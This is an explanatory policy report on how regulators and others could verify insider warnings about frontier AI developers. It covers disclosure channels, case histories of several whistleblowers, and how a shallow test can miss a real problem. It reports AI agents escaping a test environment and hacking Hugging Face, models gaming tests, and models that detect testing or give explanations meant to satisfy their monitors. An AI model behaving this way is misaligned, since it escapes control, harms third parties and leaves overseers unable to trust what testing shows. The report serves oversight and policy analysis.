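# Checking insider warnings about frontier AI: who can verify them, and why regulators may lack access to the systems

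## The warnings, the companies and the problem of checking

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who work for them sometimes warn their managers or the public that these systems are dangerous or that the companies build them carelessly. Regulators, legislators and reporters who receive such a warning often cannot tell whether it is true, because the models, test results and internal messages that would settle the question belong to the company.

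A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are all frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, describes frontier models as the top tier of foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications.

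In this report, an insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who knows things about a frontier developer that the company has not published. A disclosure is an insider's report of a danger or a wrong to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the company. The press tends to call insiders who make disclosures whistleblowers, though their employers sometimes dispute the label.

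### What insiders can see

Most people first use a model after it is finished, by typing into a text box and reading the reply. By then the company's staff have trained the model, saved versions of it along the way, tested those versions, and often used the model for the company's own coding and research. This internal deployment can begin long before any public release, and some models are never released. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from December 2025, gives internal deployment as a reason insiders matter so much, since potentially catastrophic risks could emerge while a model is still in-house, and staff may be the only source of information on whether a company follows its own voluntary safety standards.

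According to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders know least about how companies acquire their training data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before deployment, and what happens once people use them. An insider may know a good deal about the first three from doing the job. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, gave a small example in an interview that Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said that models recognising when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work.

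Logs are another example. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's researchers could investigate by reading the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Outside investigators needed OpenAI's permission to see any of these logs. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct a limited inquiry after some internal disagreement over its scope.

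### The four routes of a warning

An insider with a warning can take it to management, the board, a regulator, a legislature or the press.

Insiders usually take their warnings to management first. Management is the only recipient that already has full access to the models and records, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer. OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer criticised the policy for running the reporting channels through the company's legal team, which would also have to answer a complaint on the company's behalf. Insiders also approach senior leaders less formally. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he spoke to a board member and a senior executive in the summer of 2026 about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable.

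A regulator is a public body with some duty to enforce rules on the company. In November 2025 the European Union launched a tool that lets whistleblowers report concerns securely. Statutes such as California's SB 53 protect some of insiders' disclosures to public bodies.

Legislatures have begun to solicit warnings. Before a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited any current or former employee of the AI companies to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). A legislature that believes a warning can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write new law.

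A reporter for Transformer who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that nearly all of them first raise their concerns informally, usually more than once, and then try an official channel before they approach journalists or legislators. Social media has shortened this process for some. Coxon announced his resignation in a post on X that drew more than 115 million views, and then gave interviews.

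An insider could also take a warning to an independent organisation with technical expertise. There is no settled public channel for doing so, though a few companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff.

### From the "Right to Warn" letter to November 2026

Insiders first set out the problem collectively on 4 June 2024, when thirteen of them published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, while confidentiality agreements barred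 staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, by TIME's count, and six withheld their names. Five of the thirteen still worked at one of the two companies when the letter appeared, and of those five only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly.

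Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees, had already risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity rather than sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

1. to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish critics through their vested pay;
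2. to set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, in public as well as through those channels, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
4. to refrain from retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They also made a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, they accepted that an insider should try it before going public.

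More departures followed over the next two years. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) lists several, including those of Mrinank Sharma and Alex Turner. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. Turner announced in July that he had quit Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. None of them drew nearly as much attention as Coxon did.

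Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He resigned publicly on Tuesday 8 September 2026, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. A few days earlier, METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him. He made the broad charge that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.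 Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they too thought AI development should slow down.

On 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an external safety researcher. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns". The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say they had been pressing for more outside scrutiny and for models whose reasoning people can still read. OpenAI also referred to a further breach of trust without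 saying what it was, so the public has no way to tell which of the two conflicting accounts is right.

The City Council held its hearing on 5 October. Coxon appeared in person, while Turner and Kokotajlo joined by video link. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceXAI sent nobody, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena she had already issued.

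Coxon told the councillors he thought that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The company witnesses said safety was their firms' central concern. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know", and added that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. Menin called the reply flippant. The hearing format could settle little, because the councillors probably could not have checked a number even if Dwyer had given one.

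The next large warning appeared in the press on 24 November and concerned systems that no outsider could try. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what the companies' best models can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game them. The second is concealment, because the most advanced internal systems reportedly produce explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

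An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Hearing from them would add names and details to the warning, but would not by itself let anyone in Congress examine the models.

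### The argument for joining protection to access

The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for channels and for freedom from reprisal. None of their four commitments would have let the recipient of a warning examine a model or read a log. Whether that omission matters depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Insiders know of dangers that outsiders cannot see.
2. An outside body can act well on a warning only if it can check it.
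3. Checking requires access to the systems or the records.
4. The bodies that receive warnings lack that access.

Therefore, protection for whistleblowers must come together with audit access, a practical means for someone outside the company to examine its systems and records.

In this report, checking or verifying a claim means comparing it with evidence that depends on neither the insider's word nor the company's. A hearing where a former employee and a company representative give opposing accounts does not meet this standard, even if both are candid. Access means the practical ability to examine a model or its records, or to question the people who work on it. It differs from legal power, which is the right to compel documents, testimony or use of a model. An agency could have broad legal power to demand a model but still lack access because nobody on its staff knows how to test one.

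The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the purpose of protecting insiders is to get someone to act on what they report. The worry then is that protection alone would probably produce more warnings, both true and false, without giving recipients a better way to tell them apart. If protection has another purpose, such as fairness to the employee, it may be worth having whatever happens to the warning. The argument also applies only to recipients outside the company, since management and boards can already inspect the systems.

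Some policymakers already pair whistleblower protection with access to AI systems. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections alongside legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, under the motto "trust but verify". The New York bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, and would require third-party validation of some systems before they are deployed in the city.

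Every premise is open to challenge. A critic can dispute that insiders see hidden dangers, because much of the alarm is already public. Anthropic filled 94 of the 335 pages of its share prospectus with warnings, including of existential risk. Coxon himself also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety. It may be possible to act well on an unchecked warning. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections from staff, investigative journalism and public outrage can push companies to change course when there is no time to wait for governments. Checking may not always require access, because an insider can sometimes take the proof out, as Edward Snowden did with documents from the US National Security Agency. A regulator or legislature without its own access might be able to rely on an evaluator who already works inside, since Anthropic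 has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems.

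## What insiders claim and how far an unchecked claim can be believed

Whether checking a warning requires access to the company depends on what the warning is about. Insiders report events, describe properties of a model, criticise the company's practices, or offer judgements about the future. Each kind of claim needs different evidence to confirm it, and some of that evidence disappears within weeks.

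### Four kinds of claim

An event claim is a claim that something happened at a particular time, for example that a model attacked another company's servers, or that managers learned of an attack and kept it quiet. Evidence of the attack would be in the network traffic, the logs of what the model did and its chains of thought, and evidence of a cover-up would be in managers' messages about whom to tell. Nearly all of this belongs to the company, and much of it does not last. Companies commonly delete routine logs after weeks or months to save storage, and people can set a messaging app to erase their chats within days. Anyone who receives an event claim therefore has good reason to first ask the company to preserve its records.

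An attack on another organisation leaves a second set of records with the victim. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Neither company could have counted on keeping the break-ins secret, because the owners of those systems might have noticed. When an incident stays inside a company's own network, no one outside the company sees it.

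A property claim is about what a model is like, for example that it deceives its testers, can help someone build a weapon, or reasons in ways nobody can reliably follow. The best evidence is the model itself. If an insider says that a model lies about its work under certain conditions, a tester can recreate those conditions many times and count the lies. A dangerous skill is easier to confirm than to rule out, because one successful demonstration proves that the skill exists, while repeated failures may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. To judge monitorability, or how well a model's reasoning and actions let an overseer detect misbehaviour, a tester has to compare the raw reasoning with the actions over many runs. People can run all these tests and still disagree, as they did in 2026 over OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation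 Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, says in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

This evidence lasts as long as the company keeps the model, but the company may not keep the right version. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and then train it further. An insider might see a model deceive its testers in March, and an inspector who arrives in June might get a successor that no longer does so, or does so less visibly. The inspector needs the same checkpoint, with the same tools and instructions around it. If the company has already released the system, outsiders can do some of the checking themselves. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent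 and sexualised pictures, and anyone with an account could have tried it.

A practice claim is about how the company works, for example that it skipped tests or ran a model without the safeguards it had promised. In April 2025 insiders told reporters anonymously that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. The case appears in a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders. AIWI drew its 22 cases from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them, so the collection doesn't establish whether the insiders were right. To settle the OpenAI allegation, an inspector would need the dates of the tests and the checkpoint named in each test report, to compare with the one released. Querying the released model would not provide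 this information.

Documents like these usually outlive logs. But a test nobody ran leaves no record, so an inspector has to know what the file should contain to notice that something is missing. Staff who remember why it is missing may also leave. Occasionally a third party holds evidence of a practice. AIWI's collection also includes the allegation that xAI (now SpaceXAI) reported no child sexual abuse material in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, when other AI companies filed 67,000 AI-related reports. The clearing house has its own count, so checking that number would not require access to xAI.

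The last kind of claim is a judgement or forecast, such as that the present path ends in humans losing control of AI. No document can confirm it today, because the decisive evidence does not exist yet. Investigators can check the facts it starts from, ask whether the conclusion follows from them, and look at how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. If the forecast gives a date and a clear outcome, others can at least check it later. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Because he said "could", he would not be proved wrong if things were still under control at the end of 2027.

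### What access could check in Coxon's warning

Coxon released no documents and alleged no specific breach, so his warning is a difficult test for the argument that protection needs access. But the warning is more than a forecast, and parts of it can be checked.

Coxon said that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company's infrastructure "entirely of their own accord". The hack is public knowledge, and an investigator could check the logs to see whether any person had told the agents to do it. Coxon also called it a daily fact of the work that models recognise tests. A tester with access could check this by giving a model the same task in more and less artificial settings, comparing its behaviour, and searching its chains of thought for remarks about being in a test.

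Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften their language for the press. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that his concerns were based partly on conversations with such people. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Someone who could read the company's internal messages and interview staff in confidence could find out how common such talk is. That would establish that the fear is real, though the people who feel it could still be wrong about the danger.

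He was much vaguer about practice. *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reports that he told the New York councillors that companies have not worked out how to stop a model from pursuing goals that nobody gave it. An inspector could ask a company for its method and the evidence that it works. Anthropic's own staff had already conceded much of this. Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

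Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he told Mills of Axios that he expected the race to make companies cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". An inspector with access could test that prediction by recording the steps the company follows now and checking six months later whether any had been dropped.

Access to the systems helps least in checking the claim that made the warning famous, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they can do is hack into things and damage infrastructure. If an inspector examined every model at Anthropic and found none capable of ending humanity, that would match what Coxon already expects. He fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and no company has yet shown such a system to anyone.

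Some commentators conclude that the warning is weak. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* points out that Coxon exposed nothing nefarious, leaked no company data, and identified no line of attack or actual harm. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. This objection is serious because people usually listen to an insider who has seen something they have not. If the facts are already public, Coxon's forecast has to be judged on its reasoning, alongside the forecasts of outside researchers who have read the same papers. Stanciuc writes that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. A forecast also gives a regulator no violation to act on.

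Others treat informed judgement as evidence in itself. In his years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could watch how quickly each generation of models improved, how often his colleagues' predictions came true, and how those colleagues behaved when a deadline conflicted with caution. Little of this would appear in a document he could have leaked. A structural engineer who walks through a building and says it feels wrong has given the owner useful information, even before finding a crack. Demanding a specific breach also misses the point of many such warnings, since the 2024 letter's signatories were worried about risks that broke no law.

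A resignation like Coxon's is good evidence of what well-placed people believe, and fair evidence for some of his premises, such as that models recognise when they are being tested. It is weaker evidence that the catastrophe will happen, because a sincere and worried person might have resigned in much the same way whether or not the danger was real. An engineer's feeling that a building is unsafe deserves attention because engineers have seen buildings fail and learned the warning signs. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so nobody has been able to learn the warning signs for that.

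### Signs that a claim deserves belief

Credibility is how far a claim deserves belief before anyone has checked it, given who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it. A credible claim still needs verification, because a respected researcher who is sincere and careful might be wrong. Verification can also support a claim that had little credibility, such as when a system's logs confirm an anonymous message from a stranger.

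Nathan Labenz, for example, who now hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, was one of the outside testers of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, before its release. After two months of intensive work, he concluded that the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He asked whether there was a launch date, or a standard the model had to meet first, and got no answers. He took his concerns to a board member, and OpenAI dismissed him from the project. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Labenz saw that the company had better controls than he had thought and was releasing a weaker model first to fix problems. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he says OpenAI had left him with an impression "way worse actually than the underlying reality".

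Labenz had used the model himself and had little to gain, so most people would have rated him credible. But he was too pessimistic about the state of OpenAI's safeguards. He had access to the model but not to the company's plans, and anyone who could read those plans could have corrected him.

His case shows why it matters what an insider could have seen on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he is a good witness on how fast models improve but a less direct one on how the safety teams test them. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, so their claim that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems is about their own work. Companies also limit what employees can tell each other. Labenz recalls a former OpenAI employee saying he couldn't tell the person at the next desk what he was working on. An employee under such rules might wrongly conclude that the company isn't doing something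 because he hasn't heard about it.

Personal sacrifice is a sign of sincerity. Kokotajlo risked equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, and few people would do that for a claim they did not believe. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic, but he had been there for only four months and still holds equity in OpenAI. A very large sacrifice makes lying less likely, but it does little to rule out error, because mistaken people also make sacrifices.

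Motive is harder to judge, partly because an insider usually has more than one. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That addresses the suspicion that insiders talk of danger to advertise how powerful their products are. He still has a financial interest through his OpenAI equity, though it is hard to say whether his warning would raise or lower its value. He may also benefit in other ways. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and told WIRED that he might next write independent commentary or work for an auditing agency. Labenz admits that in 2022 he had to resist imagining himself as the hero of a magazine story. Such motives don't make a claim false, but they suggest where the insider might have exaggerated, and so which details to check first.

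People who deny the danger have financial motives too, so discounting every speaker who has one would leave very few. Jensen Huang, who called the safety fears "made up", heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits enormously from AI's expansion. The heads of Western developers who called for a slowdown might gain if new rules kept cheaper Chinese models out of their markets, though Tom's Hardware, which raises this possibility, calls it speculation.

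Agreement among insiders is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him, including Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, who called his account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers (more than 1,300 according to Nolan) had signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Lichtenberg warns against reading too much into the scale of all this. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on the "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so although Coxon's post drew about a hundred times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February, that is no reason to think Coxon any more likely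 to be right.

The companies' hiring could also produce agreement among insiders. Anthropic asks every candidate, in a culture interview, about placing the company's mission above its future share price, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). A company that presents itself as the cautious one and selects for commitment to its mission will tend to hire people who already worry about AI, so their agreement partly reflects who was hired.

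Views from outside the companies offer a useful comparison, but they differ. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI as the cause. Nolan notes that 10% is close to Hubinger's estimate. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The higher figure for the narrower question suggests that wording strongly affects such answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes "our survey suggests not" and reports that researchers frequently worried about misuse instead.

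Perhaps the most useful sign that a claim is credible is detail that someone could prove false. An insider who names the test, the date and the checkpoint tells an investigator where to look and takes a risk that a liar would usually avoid. The claim that OpenAI cut its evaluations from months to days is specific enough to be proved false, but "Neither company is acting responsibly" is not. Vagueness is only weak evidence against an insider, though, because details can also identify the source. AIWI's collection includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that was leaked to the press. An anonymous insider who knows of such a tool might leave out the details that would make the claim easy to check.

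### How far insiders trust their own judgement

Insiders are often unsure whether what they have seen is serious. AIWI has surveyed employees of frontier developers about this. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results on Labenz's podcast in August 2025, while the survey was still running. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network, later issued a public call for responses, and collected no names.

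Roughly half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to assess risks. In Koch's paraphrase, one found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and feared turning a minor issue into a major crisis. All respondents were either "not confident at all" or "not very confident" that the government would understand a concern or act on it. More than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers.

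Koch reported these results as shares, without giving the number of respondents or the exact wording of the questions. If ten people answered, a unanimous result would be compatible with about a quarter of all insiders thinking otherwise, even if AIWI had picked the ten at random. With a hundred respondents, that figure would fall to about 3%. AIWI did not pick them at random, since it reached many of them through its own contacts, and people who answer a survey about whistleblowing have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have. The wording matters as much as the number, because Koch described the doubt as being about judging risks in general, while Labenz, introducing the same result, described it as being about whether "specific observations constitute a serious cause for concern". An employee could easily feel confident about one and not the other.

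AIWI has since prepared a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how insiders evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking trivial questions that only staff could answer and by looking at how people complete the form. On the page describing the survey, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor metadata on survey completion. These statements are hard to reconcile, because it is difficult to confirm that an anonymous person is an insider without learning something that might identify them.

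If the early figure of one half is even roughly right, it affects how to read the warnings that do arrive. Employees who doubt their own judgement are probably less likely to speak. Fear also deters some of them. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels. The insiders who come forward are therefore likely to be more confident and less fearful than those who don't, but neither quality makes them more accurate. Some well-founded concerns will go unreported because the employees who have them can't tell whether they are well-founded.

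AIWI addresses this with a service called Third Opinion, which lets an insider put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. It could stop some false alarms. But the expert hears only a general description of the problem, so the insider still has to work out whether the expert's answer fits what is happening at the company.

### A company's denial

A company's denial of a warning is also a claim, and outsiders can't check it any more easily than the insider's. It can be judged by the same signs. The company is very well placed to know the truth, but it has as strong a motive to mislead as anyone, particularly in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was approaching a public share offering that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. A false denial also carries little risk if no outsider can expose it.

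A company's denial gives the public almost no information if the company would have issued the same denial had the accusation been true. Statements against a company's own interest are more credible. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had little reason to invent their announcements that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A denial with details that someone could check also deserves more weight than a general assurance that safety comes first.

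A company's silence is harder to interpret. Anthropic made no corporate response in the first days after Coxon's resignation, and a company might keep quiet because the charge is true, because it is too vague to answer, or because a lawyer advised it. Labenz's case suggests that silence can even make a company look worse than it is. OpenAI had better answers to his questions than it was willing to give, and Labenz, who had been a tester, became a critic because it withheld them.

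The US government is not well placed to decide between the two sides. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the key findings is that the government cannot verify what frontier developers claim. The survey collected opinions and did not test any agency's skills, but many of the experts had worked in government. IST reports that 47% had worked in the Defense Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Members of Congress have begun to draw a similar conclusion. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in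 place until independent oversight exists.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose an outsider gets to test a model after a warning and finds nothing wrong. That result should reassure people only to the extent that the test was likely to find the problem if it existed. The following example uses invented numbers to make this precise.

Suppose an insider warns that a model hides its mistakes from the people who supervise it. Before the warning, an informed outsider would have put the chance of this at 5%. Suppose such a warning is also ten times as likely when the problem is real as when it is not. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, the outsider multiplies the odds by ten. The 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%.

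In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 50 have the problem. Insiders warn about 20 of those 50 (40%) and 38 of the 950 without it (4%), which gives the factor of ten. Of the 58 warnings, 20 are true.

Now an outside tester examines all 58 models. With shallow access, perhaps a few days of sending the model questions, the tester would catch a real problem 20% of the time, and with deep access, 90% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms, so in both cases the tester clears all 38 models without the problem, along with some that have it.

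| Stage | Models with the problem | Models without it | Chance that the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning, before any test | 20 | 38 | about 34% |
| After a shallow test finds nothing | 16 | 38 | about 30% |
| After a deep test finds nothing | 2 | 38 | 5% |

A clean result from the shallow test does little to clear the company or an honest safety team. After such a test, the company could truthfully announce that outside experts had examined its model and found no sign of the problem, but a careful reader should lower their estimate of the chance that the problem exists only from 34% to 30%. A clean result from the deep test would return the estimate to 5%, where it was before the insider spoke.

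A shallow test that finds the problem proves it as conclusively as a deep one, because the tests in this example never give false alarms. Shallow access is therefore worth having, provided nobody treats a failure to find anything as proof that the problem is absent. A company can't easily make up for shallow access by allowing more shallow tests. It would take ten or eleven of them to equal one deep test, and only if each had an independent chance of catching the problem. Testers who all send questions through the same text box will tend to miss the same things.

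The weight given to the warning can also be varied. If worried people join a company and resign from it whether or not the danger is real, a resignation might be only twice as likely when the danger is real, and the probability would rise from 5% to just under 10%. If a first warning had raised the probability to 34%, a second insider who saw the problem independently, and whose warning was also ten times as likely if true, would raise it to 84%. It would stay at 34% if the second insider only repeated the first.

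Nobody knows a test's detection rate exactly, and models that recognise tests make it harder to estimate. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a test that appears to have a 90% detection rate could have a rate of only 20% without the tester noticing. Before relying on a clean result, a regulator would want to know whether the tester could have noticed such a gap. One way to check is to plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the same test finds it.

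## What evidence an insider may hand over

An insider who handed over the right checkpoint, its logs and its test reports would save everyone else from having to test the system from outside. But insiders have usually signed contracts that forbid this, and trade-secret law exposes them to lawsuits and prosecution. Company security makes copying files difficult and easy to trace. Some of the evidence is also dangerous to spread. Whistleblower laws remove part of the legal risk, but most of them protect the insider's job and barely address taking files.

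### Contracts, and the case of Daniel Kokotajlo

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal what the company has not published, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based entirely on public facts. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can still call the company reckless but cannot give the internal reasons.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture predated November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon rehired him. Three directors focused on AGI safety then lost their seats, which strengthened his concerns. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish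 research on the risks of AGI, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Employees who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

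The news site Vox published the story in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported on company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and had his signature, though this does not prove he had read them. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity or hold them to the non-disparagement terms.

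Outsiders could confirm this practice because every departing employee had received the paperwork. No such document supported Kokotajlo's larger claim about how OpenAI would behave near AGI. His confidentiality agreement also still bound him, so he could publish his opinion of the company but not the internal information that had led him to it.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded to the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Senators noted, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a channel, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

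US law already overrides some of these contracts. A securities rule, for example, bars companies from using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But an unenforceable clause can still frighten an employee who has no lawyer. In arguing for new legislation, Senator Grassley's office (2025) says that some AI companies' severance and confidentiality terms deter staff from disclosing information to the federal government, including Congress.

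### Trade secrets, security and dangerous details

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and architecture clearly qualify, and training methods and many test results probably do too. Under US federal law, the owner can sue a person who takes or discloses a trade secret, and anyone who steals one for someone's economic benefit can go to prison for up to ten years. A whistleblower would usually lack that motive, but could still face a ruinous civil suit.

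Insiders also face practical problems in handing over evidence. The weights of a frontier model take up a lot of storage, and running them requires specialised servers that few recipients own. Logs are smaller, but a well-run company records who opens each file, so an anonymous source who copies a log may reveal their identity.

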